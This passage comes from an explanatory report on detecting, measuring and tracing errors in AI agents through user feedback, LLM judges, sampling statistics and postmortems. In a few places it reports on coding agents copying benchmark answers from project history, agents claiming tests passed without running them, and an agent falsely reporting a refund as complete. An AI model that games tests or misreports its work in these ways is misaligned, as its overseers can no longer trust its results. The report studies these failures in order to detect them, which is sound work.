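If a customer gets a correct answer about delivery and then writes, "Can you also gift-wrap it?", they are making a new request, and the earlier answer was fine. But Liu, Zhang and Choi treat a similar message, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", as feedback, because it implies that the first plot did not fully satisfy the user.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, has a stricter rule. A message counts as pushback if the user corrects the agent, stops it, or changes the approach because of what it did. Giving the next step or adding information the agent could not have had does not count. This rule is better suited to finding errors because it takes account of what the agent could have known.

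Applying the rule requires reading the whole conversation. When the customer writes, "Send the refund to my card, not as store credit", the agent made an error only if it should already have known that she wanted the money on her card. The labels in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) would not separate these cases, because "providing clarification" covers both users who clarify their own ambiguous request and users who correct a chatbot's misunderstanding.

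Users also contradict their earlier requirements without saying so. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested whether language models could distinguish these implicit conflicts from open revisions and normal dialogue. The models' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 52%, and they tended to mistake implicit conflicts for normal dialogue. A judge that misses such a conflict may record an error when the agent drops the old requirement to follow the new one.

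Silence is even harder to interpret. A customer who receives the right return address has no reason to write again, and neither does one who wrongly believes the shop has paid her refund. Both conversations end the same way, so the shop should not count silence as approval.

Other users go silent because they have given up. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and used models to judge each session's outcome from its transcript. It counted a session that ran into trouble as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. Apparent novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Complaints and corrections may therefore underrepresent the problems of inexperienced users.

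Some datasets omit abandoned work. *SWE-chat* does not capture a session if the user discards all of the agent's output, because the log is never saved with the code. The sessions it does capture have an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and each scored zero, the average across all sessions would be 58.6.

Users sometimes praise an agent for answering a request it should have refused. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In examples they read, users praised models for answering inappropriate requests, and some users in LMSYS-Chat-1M used praise to encourage a model to carry out harmful tasks. But in WildChat, the requests that led to praise were also the best written on average, so some of that praise may have been for good answers to demanding requests.

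At the shop, a customer might thank the agent for a refund that company policy forbids. To catch this error, a reviewer or LLM judge would have to compare the refund with the policy. The amount of praise also varies with users' habits. Anthropic found that managers had the highest rate of verified success among the large occupational groups, but suggested that managers may be more likely to confirm they got what they asked for.

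### Whether the feedback applies to other users

Feedback can be sincere and clear but concern only one person. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. A developer who treated this as a general correction would make every pasta recipe vegan.

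Before testing whether feedback helps models improve their replies, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each piece of negative feedback extracted from real conversations should apply to all future users who ask the same question. It judged that 47.9% of the feedback should. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these judgments, marked 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect, and did not know enough to assess the rest.

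Feedback that doesn't apply to other customers may still reveal errors, especially in an agent that acts on individual accounts. If a customer tells a shop's agent "I said order 48213, not 48231", the correction won't help the agent serve anyone else, but it suggests that the agent looked up the wrong order. If several customers write something similar, the agent probably has a fault in how it copies order numbers. The shop should therefore decide whether the agent made an error separately from whether the correction applies to other customers.

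## Finding errors in logs and estimating how common they are

Customers often don't report errors, so the shop also needs to search its logs for them. The table shows four ways to do this.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading traces | A few dozen full traces | People note what went wrong, then sort the notes | A list of failure types, with examples | Covers few sessions, and readers miss errors |
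| Fixed checks | Replies, tool outputs, database records | Code tests a rule on every session | Sessions that break the rule | Misses anything the rule doesn't describe |
| LLM judge | Traces and written criteria | A model compares each trace with the criteria | A label, often with a reason | False alarms, and errors outside the criteria |
| Grouping | Many sessions or single steps | Software puts similar ones together, and a model names each group | Named groups for people to inspect | Groups by topic, mixing good answers with bad |

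### Reading traces and naming the failures

Reading usually comes first, because a developer can't write a check or instruct a judge without knowing what to look for. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sets out a procedure:

1. Read the 20 most recent failed runs from the request to the end, taking free-form notes. Include runs that look successful but in which the agent skipped verification.
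2. Give each run one main failure, the earliest one that materially changed its path to success.
3. Extend the reading to about 100 traces that cover different tasks, outcomes, model versions and tools.
4. Sort the notes into five to ten failure types.

Reviewing the first 20 runs also shows whether the traces contain enough information to explain a failure. In the shop's lamp case, reviewers would record the refunds agent's false "Refund complete" as the main failure and would not count the support agent's repetition of it separately. The team then uses the frequency of each type of failure to decide what to measure first, and considers the harm it causes and how much work the repair would take when deciding what to fix first. These frequencies are only a rough guide because the team chose the 100 traces for variety, not at random.

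People who read hundreds of runs can still miss some types of failure. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) compared an automatically generated list of failure types with one that experts had written after reading about 500 runs on each of three benchmarks. The automatic list contained types that the experts' list lacked.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students watched recordings of agents operating phones and agreed 88.4% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded. Agreeing on the type of error is harder. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labeled agent runs with 17 error codes and made the same decision 86.8% of the time, but most codes don't apply to most runs, so two people would often agree by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.47.

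Much of this disagreement may arise because readers miss defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people independently read 80 conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, including 8 that both identified. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one reader had caught a real defect that the other had missed. A count from a single reader is therefore likely to be too low.

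### Fixed checks

A fixed check is ordinary code that tests a rule on every session. Sentry's check for invented speakers, for example, compares every name in an answer with the tool's output and the speaker database, and needs no LLM judge. The shop could have caught the lamp case with a similar rule that whenever a reply says a refund has gone through, the refund tool must have returned "paid".

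Many failures in real use leave evidence that code can find. *TraceDance* (2026) used models to extract undesirable behaviors from 20,000 sessions with Claude Code and another agent, OpenClaw, then selected recurring ones that could be located from recorded events. These included claiming that tests had passed when the agent had not run any, and retrying a failed action without changing anything.

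Checks take so little compute that they can run on every log, but they depend on wording. A check that looks for "refund" and "paid" would miss the reply "Your money is on its way". The speaker check would pass an answer that gives a real speaker the wrong talk, and it might flag "Jen" if the database has "Jennifer". In *Taxi*, which describes a system for searching agent logs, Dar (2026) rates text patterns as giving only partial coverage for this reason. Dar recommends writing a check after each bug fix, so that the team notices if the bug comes back.

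A check can also work correctly but measure the wrong thing. Sentry's *Automate AI agent error triage with Claude Routines* includes a report from Claude's daily review of an agent's recent conversations. Of 400 sampled conversations, 83 (21%) contained at least one tool error, but the agent had mostly corrected these by trying again, and Claude found no wrong conclusions in the conversations it spot-checked. Counting every tool error as an agent error would have greatly overestimated how common agent errors were. Sentry also advises sampling conversations without tool errors, to catch silent failures.

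### LLM judges

An LLM judge can apply criteria that are hard to express in code, such as whether a reply answers the customer's question, but it can only assess what the developer shows it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and gave a judge only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the fault. It flagged the original, correct runs just as often because the text it read was identical, so these rates are not evidence that it detected the faults.

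Mohammadi therefore subtracts the judge's flag rate on the correct runs from its flag rate on the faulty ones. For these faults the difference was 0. It rose to 0.69 when the judge saw every step but still graded only the reply, and to a perfect 1.00 when the judge was told to check each step. The shop shouldn't expect a perfect score, because faults in real sessions are messier than these single insertions, but it should give its judge the tool outputs and tell it to check them.

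Judges also miss problems that their instructions don't mention. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes coding agents that found the answers to test tasks by reading the project's saved history. Claude Opus 4.6 classified one such action as a routine investigation step, and identified the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit.

Even when an LLM judge detects a problem, the surrounding software may not act on it. Zhang and colleagues compared the ordering agent's automatic quality gate with human review of simulated conversations. In a batch of 100, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate reported none. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response, or broke a hard-coded rule. It didn't use the judge's scores, although the paper presents the result as a failure of LLM judging.

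The judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations in a related set. Of these notes, 114 concerned order confirmation or cart contents, and the judge filed 113 of those under "brand voice" because its form had no suitable category. Nobody checked how many of the 125 notes were right, so the judge's precision and recall are unknown. The case is still a good reason to build the judge's categories from failures that reviewers have found and to send its flags to someone who will read them.

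Some researchers measure a judge's precision by having people check the runs it flags. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) did this for Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce. A reviewer writes a question about agent behavior, and Docent has a model answer it for every transcript. Precision was 87% (49 runs) and 94% (36 runs) for two questions about breaking instructions, and 100% (31 runs) for a question about whether the agent had verified its work. The researchers did not measure recall, because finding missed cases in long transcripts is much harder.

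According to Zhang and colleagues, most studies report how often a judge agrees with people. The judge in *AlphaDiana* agreed with each human annotator 88.0% of the time on average, slightly more often than the annotators agreed with each other. This suggests that the judge could replace one of the annotators on similar runs, but the judge and both annotators may have missed the same errors.

### Grouping similar sessions

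Grouping tools can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool that Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude. It works as follows:

1. A model summarizes one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers.
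3. A standard algorithm, k-means, groups the summaries whose numbers are close together.
4. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and description.
5. The tool arranges the groups in a hierarchy, which an analyst can explore.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations, the shop's monthly total, cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But the categories were topics, so the test doesn't show that Clio can find errors. Clio would probably put the shop's true and false answers about refunds in the same group. The shop could ask for a summary of how each reply differs from the tool's output, but the result would depend on whether the summarizing model detected the difference. Clio also discards very small groups to protect privacy, which could hide a rare fault.

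Some tools sort failures that developers have already identified. *ProbeAgent* (2026) groups failed runs and writes a description of each group. On a set of 1,244 failures, a classifier that matched failures to these descriptions agreed with the original grouping 88.5% of the time, excluding failures it matched to no group. The grouping helps show which failures belong together, but the agreement rate doesn't measure how well the tool can find failures among many successful sessions.

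Dar's system groups individual steps instead of whole sessions, which can reveal an unnecessary step that an agent repeats across thousands of runs. Dar warns that long blocks of code can distort the groups and that groups built from old logs may not suit an agent whose behavior has changed.

Another approach is to compare sets of runs and look for behavior that is more common in one of them. Hodoscope summarizes each action, places summaries with similar meanings near each other on a map, and highlights the areas where one set has more actions than the others. On a coding benchmark called Commit0, it highlighted a model that was copying answers from the project's history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

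Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a person must read before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehavior. On three benchmarks, the averages were 1, 4 and 3 actions in Hodoscope's suggested order, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. The shop could use the same method to compare sessions before and after an update, though it would help less with a fault that is equally common in both versions. Omissions are also hard to spot this way. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* points out that a run with a missing step can look like ordinary text and tool use.

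Once a pattern turns up in a few traces, the team needs to know how common it is. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) uses some models to propose hypotheses from a sample of traces and others to test each hypothesis on every trace. In one example, an agent had answered 112 expert-level questions wrongly after using Python. In 94 of these cases, the code ran without errors but used the wrong mathematical model.

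Experts who used the resulting reports to improve an agent raised its performance by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 points for the best alternative. The reports therefore seem useful for fixing agents. Their counts of how many traces fit each hypothesis are less certain, because a language model classifies the traces and will get some wrong.

### Checking labels against other records

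Developers can test a model's labels by comparing them with records that don't depend on its judgment. In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had a model label the kind of work in each transcript, then compared the labels with telemetry that automatically recorded whether any lines of code were added or deleted. More than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code showed code changes.

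This is good evidence that the label usually fits, but it doesn't show how many sessions with code changes received a different label, or whether the code worked. The study's success labels have weaker support. Anthropic reports that its classifiers' results correlate with telemetry in the expected directions and agree with a stronger model's on most sessions, but warns that some sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

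The shop can check some of the judge's labels automatically. If the judge labels a session "refund paid", a program can look up the payment. But payment records don't show whether the agent explained the returns policy correctly, so people still have to read some sessions.

### Random and targeted samples

Suppose the shop tries a new judge with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95%. As before, 4% of the shop's 100,000 monthly sessions contain a material error.

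| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 3,200 | 800 | 4,000 |
| No error | 4,800 | 91,200 | 96,000 |
| Total | 8,000 | 92,000 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 8% of sessions, twice the true error rate, and only 40% of the flags are real.

These flags are still useful for finding errors. A team that reads 500 flagged sessions will find about 200 errors, while 500 random sessions will contain about 20. But the team can't use the flagged sample to estimate how common errors are, because it would get a rate of 40% instead of about 4%. A team that reads only flagged sessions will also miss every error that the judge fails to flag.

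The shop can get both benefits by sampling flagged and unflagged sessions separately. Suppose it reads 250 of each and finds 100 errors among the flagged sessions and 2 among the unflagged ones. The combined share, 102 in 500 or 20%, overstates the error rate because flagged sessions are half of the sample but only 8% of all sessions. Weighting each group by its share of all sessions gives an estimate of 8% × 100/250 + 92% × 2/250, or about 3.9%. The margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for 500 sessions chosen at random.

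*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, used this design to check its judge. An expert read 100 failing runs, half of them flagged by the judge. Of the 50 flagged runs, 36 contained real violations, a precision of 72%. The 50 unflagged runs contained none. The judge had therefore correctly cleared 50 of the 64 runs without violations, a specificity of 78% in this sample. Weighting the runs to match the actual proportions of flagged and unflagged runs raised the estimate to 90.5%.

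Measuring recall takes the most reading. At the shop, only one unflagged session in 115 contains an error, so reviewers would have to read about 5,750 unflagged sessions to find 50 that contain errors.

### Correcting the judge's count

If the shop knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the true error rate from the flagged rate. A session can get a flag because it contains an error and the judge catches it, or because it contains no error and the judge raises a false alarm. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, this gives:

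flagged rate = recall × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)

Rearranging the equation gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

error rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.03 / 0.75, which recovers the true rate of 4%.

The correction needs accurate values for recall and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both on a calibration set of sessions that people have labeled. These estimates are reliable only if the human labels are right and the judge performs as well on the rest of the logs as on the labeled sessions.

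Small mistakes in estimating specificity matter most when errors are rare. If the shop's judge had a specificity of 94%, the same 8% flagged rate would mean an error rate of 2.7% instead of 4%, and at 96% it would mean 5.3%. Changing the recall from 80% to 70% would only raise the estimate to 4.6%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also found that false positives cause most of the bias for rare violations.

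Calibrating the judge therefore takes a lot of human review. If reviewers checked it on 200 error-free sessions, they would know its specificity only to within about 3 percentage points, and the corrected error rate could be anywhere from 0% to nearly 8%. With 2,000 error-free sessions, the range would be about 2.8% to 5.2%, even if they knew the recall exactly. But reviewers would have to read about 2,080 random sessions to find 2,000 without errors. Counting the errors in those 2,080 sessions would give an error rate of 4%, plus or minus about 0.8 points, which is more precise than the corrected estimate.

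The correction therefore saves work mainly when the shop can use one calibration set for several months. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a calibration set for different models assumes the judge's accuracy stays the same. The judge might raise more false alarms if a new version of the agent writes longer replies, and it might handle questions about a new product badly.

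The same paper considers PPI++, a method that starts from the error rate in the human-labeled sample and uses the judge only to adjust it. Suppose people find errors in 4.5% of a random sample, and the judge flags 9% of that sample but 8% of all sessions. The sample probably contains slightly too many bad sessions, so the method lowers the estimate. A weight of about 0.39 suits the shop's judge, so the result is 4.5% − 0.39 × (9% − 8%), or about 4.1%.

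The Rogan–Gladen correction fails when a judge flags good and bad sessions at the same rate. Its denominator, recall + specificity − 1, is the same difference in flag rates that Mohammadi used. That difference was zero for the judge that was given only unchanged replies, so no correction could have recovered the error rate. When the difference is small but not zero, slight changes in the judge's measured accuracy can change the estimate a lot.

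The formula can also produce a negative error rate, which is impossible. If the shop's judge flagged only 4% of sessions, the estimate would be −1.3%, because a judge with a specificity of 95% should raise false alarms on nearly 5% of sessions even if the agent made no errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero. The judge in that study had a recall of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94. To show the uncertainty, the paper recalculates each estimate 10,000 times with randomly varied values for the flagged rate, recall and specificity, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

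The formula can't estimate the true defect rate from a gate that reports no errors at all, like the one on the ordering agent. Zhang and colleagues also estimate that a gate that does report errors might miss so many that the true defect rate is three to six times the reported rate. This is only an illustration, as they acknowledge, because they didn't measure the gate's specificity. With a flagged rate of 10% and a recall of 20%, the true rate would be 50% if the gate never raised false alarms, but 33% if its specificity were 95%.

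### How many sessions to read

Suppose the shop's reviewers read 300 random sessions and find no errors of a particular kind, such as revealing another customer's address. The true rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 sessions would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The shop can therefore set an upper bound of about 1% at the 95% confidence level, which still allows for 1,000 such sessions a month. Dividing 3 by the number of sessions gives approximately this bound, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

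The same rule applies to ScopeBench's perfect recall. Finding no violations in 50 unflagged runs gives an upper bound of about 6% on the share of such runs that contain violations, so the judge may have missed some.

The shop would have to read about 3,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, an error that affects 0.1% of sessions. If the shop can write a fixed check for the error, the check will find cases with far less effort.

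Comparing two versions takes even more reading. Suppose the shop wants to know whether a change has reduced the error rate from 4% to 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference in either direction when none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The number of sessions it needs from each version is approximately:

7.85 × [0.04 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.97] / (0.04 − 0.03)² ≈ 5,300

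The value 7.85 comes from the 5% and 80% targets. The two products in brackets measure how much the counts vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the shop wants to detect. Reviewers would have to read 10,600 sessions in total, which would take almost 900 hours at five minutes each. Detecting a fall from 4% to 2% would require only about 1,140 sessions per version.

All three calculations assume that the shop picks sessions at random, that errors occur independently, and that reviewers catch every error. But errors often come in bursts, for example when a supplier's tool fails for an afternoon, so the shop would need to review more sessions, spread over a longer period. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, the upper bound from 300 clean sessions rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

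An LLM judge can read far more sessions than people can, but its mistakes make it harder to compare versions of the agent. If the true error rate fell from 4% to 3%, the shop's flagged rate would fall only from 8% to 7.25%. Detecting this would take about 19,700 sessions per version, which is feasible for a judge with 100,000 sessions a month to read. But if the judge's specificity slipped from 95% to 94.2% on the new version, the flagged rate would stay at 8%, hiding the improvement. The shop should therefore have people label a random sample from each version before it relies on the judge's comparison.

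## Tracing complaints and failed runs to their cause

A company can learn from an error count whether its agent has a problem, but not what to change. To find a cause, engineers usually start with a single failed run. They reproduce it, find the first step that made failure likely, and work out whether the model, the prompt, a tool, the data or a server caused the failure. When many users complain at once, engineers also have to compare the complaints with a record of what the company changed and when.

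### Working back from one failure

Sentry's *Debugging our AI search assistant with agent tracing* describes a bug that engineers traced this way. The assistant turns plain English requests into queries in Sentry's own search syntax. While testing the product themselves, the engineers noticed that queries on numerical fields defined by customers returned no results. For example, a shop that records the number of items in each cart could ask for purchases of more than 10 items and get nothing back.

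The engineers found the trace by filtering the logs by time, agent and their own email address. It contained the model's instructions, output and tool calls, with links to the requests the tools had made to Sentry's servers. The fault was in the instructions. The harness used a tool call's result to list the available fields in the prompt, but it gave only their bare names. The search syntax requires a longer form for these fields, such as `tags[bug_predictions_count, number]`.

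The error was in the prompt, though anyone who saw only the failed query would probably have blamed the model. The team wrote a test that reproduced the bug, then corrected the prompt. After the release, they reran the query and confirmed in the new trace that the live prompt contained the right form.

Reproducing a failure is often harder than this. According to Sentry, developers can reproduce some failures on their own computers with stand-in tool outputs, but others depend on what a live tool returned, the version of the model, or a server fault. A model's output also varies between attempts. If a fault appears in one attempt in five, an engineer who tries the request five times has a 33% chance of never seeing it. Even if a repair did nothing, there would be an 11% chance of 10 successful attempts in a row. It takes 14 attempts to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%.

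The next task is to find the step where the run went wrong. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines the "decisive error step" as the earliest critical error that causes the failure. In the shop's lamp case, this is span 8, the refunds agent's false "Refund complete". An engineer could check this by replacing span 8 with "Refund waiting for approval" and letting the run continue. If the support agent then tells the customer that the refund is waiting for approval, span 8 was decisive. The replay should use recorded tool outputs, or it might issue a second refund.

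The engineer still has to explain why span 8 went wrong, and can do so by changing one input at a time and replaying the step several times.

| Suspected cause | Change before replaying span 8 |
|---|---|
| Model | Use a different model |
| Prompt | Add a rule that a refund is complete only if the tool returned "paid" |
| Tool | Make the tool return "Not paid: waiting for approval" instead of "Queued for manual approval" |
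| Data | Correct the order record, if it was wrong |
| Server | Send the identical request to a different server |

More than one of these changes may work. For example, a clearer tool message and a stronger model might each prevent the error. The shop would then choose between them based on cost and how many other errors each would prevent. The clearer message is cheaper and would help any agent that uses the tool.

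Data faults can require a longer search, because the agent's trace may show only that a wrong value arrived. *DataTrace* (2026) tested whether models could follow a wrong value back through the tables it was calculated from. GPT-5's accuracy was 88% when the cause was one link away and 67% when it was three links away. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 38% to 6%. Weaker models tended to search in the right direction but stop about one link short. GPT-5-mini named no cause in 60% of cases but was right in 88% of the others. An engineer would probably find this more useful than a guess in every case.

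### How well software finds the faulty step

Several research groups have tried to automate the search for the faulty step, mostly using two benchmarks from 2025, Who&When and TRAIL. *DeFA* (2026) describes Who&When as a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. People labeled the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. Software generated some of the teams and people built the others, whose runs are much longer. According to *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), TRAIL has 148 traces (117 from GAIA, a set of general research tasks, and 31 from coding tasks), with errors labeled by location and by 21 categories.

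Methods designed for the task still miss the faulty step in at least half of Who&When runs. *FALAT* (2026) follows the dependencies between steps, and its best configuration named the exact step in 46.0% of the generated teams' runs and 29.1% of the hand-built teams' runs. It named the responsible agent in 68.0% and 73.0% of those runs, respectively. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), filtering out irrelevant details before the search raised GPT-5's step accuracy by 13.6 percentage points, and the best combination of methods reached 50.0%.

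Using a newer or larger model isn't enough to solve the problem. *ReCast* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash to check runs step by step. They found the faulty step in 11% to 32% of cases on Who&When and a similar benchmark, TraceElephant. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found no clear improvement with model size. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and each averaged only 40% to 44% accuracy, even when answers up to three steps before the labeled step were accepted.

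Faulty steps are particularly hard to find in long traces. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), a method called AgentLocate found the faulty step in 50% of runs under 3,000 tokens by hand-built agent teams, but in none over 5,200. None of the four methods compared succeeded on any run over 12,000 tokens, and real sessions are often far longer. The percentages suggest that each length group contained only about six runs, so the exact figures are unreliable.

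*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports much higher scores on TRAIL, using a method that examines each span with its own short prompt. The method found 82% of the labeled error locations in the research traces and 86% in the coding traces, and got both the location and the category right for 62% and 64%. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* notes that these scores measure recall, so false alarms don't lower them, and a program that flagged every span would get a perfect location score. On a category score that does penalize false alarms, the span-by-span method got 0.55 and 0.70 out of 1.

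*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* used 143 TRAIL traces for a harder test, in which the judge had to pick a single step. GPT-4o never picked the right step, though it came within two steps of it in 18% of traces. Always choosing the middle step would have been right in 10% of the research traces and 3% of the coding traces. GPT-4o is an old model, so a current one might do better.

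Results can also look good because a benchmark is easy. *AgentTrace* (2026) found the root cause in 94.9% of 550 scenarios, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4. But random guessing was right 9.1% of the time, which implies about 11 possible answers per scenario, fewer than the roughly 32 spans in each TRAIL trace.

Real failures are also harder because engineers often don't have the correct answer to the task, which the benchmark supplies, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. Who&When also contains only failed runs, so it doesn't test whether a method can tell that something went wrong. On the other hand, exact scores may be too strict, since some runs in a successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, have more than one acceptable answer.

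At these accuracy levels, the shop could use such a tool to suggest where an engineer should start reading, but the engineer should replay the suggested step to confirm that it caused the problem before changing the agent.

### Three server bugs in August 2025

Some faults are almost impossible to recognize from a single run because a bad answer caused by a faulty server can look like an ordinary model mistake. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three such faults overlapped.

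| Fault | Began | Fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | September 4, reaching all platforms by September 18 | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 |
| Wrong server setting | August 25 | September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code |
| Compiler bug | August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both) | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 | The likeliest next token sometimes dropped out of consideration |

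The misrouted requests went to servers Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read much longer inputs. At first, this affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers misrouted more requests, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted.

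Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. The share of affected requests also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. These differences, together with the other two faults, produced contradictory complaints that seemed to have no common cause.

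Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on tests whose scores vary by chance.

A misrouting fault can be hard to detect from an overall score. Suppose the model solves 80% of coding tasks on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall success rate would fall by only 0.16 percentage points. By the same formula used for the shop's two versions, a team would need almost a million tasks from before the fault and another million from after it to detect the fall reliably. With 16% misrouted, it would need about 2,600 from each period. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take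 only about 80 tasks on each, but it is hard to know that this is the comparison to make.

Anthropic's privacy rules also kept its engineers from reading many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs, especially those that users hadn't reported. Even a thumbs-down without a comment can help, because it may give an engineer access to the conversation.

The compiler bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on details such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related fault in December 2024. It removed the workaround in August 2025, believing it had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the deeper bug. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too as a precaution. This was reasonable, because reversing a recent change is often easier than proving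 that it caused the problem.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The following spring, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the harness.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Time in effect | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | 34 days | Seemed less intelligent |
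| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 | 15 days | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices |
| Length limits in the prompt | April 16 | April 20 | 4 days | Worse code |

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In its tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and Anthropic judged the trade-off worthwhile. When users complained, Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default. Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind the loss of quality. Its tests had detected that loss, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* states that internal tests caught none of the three problems.

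The change to idle sessions contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. After a session had been idle for an hour, the harness was supposed to remove old reasoning once, to make the session faster and cheaper to resume. Instead, it removed the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the harness removed even the current turn's reasoning. Anthropic believes that the bug also made users reach their usage limits sooner, because the harness could no longer reuse stored work from earlier requests.

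This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product. It occurred only in sessions resumed after more than an hour idle. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from the engineers. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The team took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

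Afterwards, Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Given the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on sound code.

The length limits were prompt instructions to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more detail, at most 100 in the final answer. Anthropic had tested the limits for several weeks without seeing a regression. During the investigation, its engineers removed lines from the prompt and ran a wider set of tests to measure each line's effect. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits. That figure doesn't measure the overall decline users experienced.

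Users who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Comparing products in this way can help locate a fault, because if they share a model and only one gets worse, the most likely cause is the harness. Anthropic now plans to have more employees use the public version of Claude Code, run a broad set of tests on every prompt change, and release risky changes gradually.

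A fix also has to reach users. InfoQ reports that one Reddit user still found the length instructions in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The claim is unconfirmed, but opening a live trace, as Sentry's engineers did, would show whether the instructions were still there.

### One set of logs from outside the company

Before Anthropic published its explanation, a GitHub issue presented an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the account that posted the issue to Stella Laurenzo, who holds that position at AMD. The issue says "we" searched months of logs from a consistent working environment. However, the GitHub user benvanik (2026) published a report with the same counts, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, and says Claude produced it from his own data. The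 files may therefore come from one engineer rather than a team.

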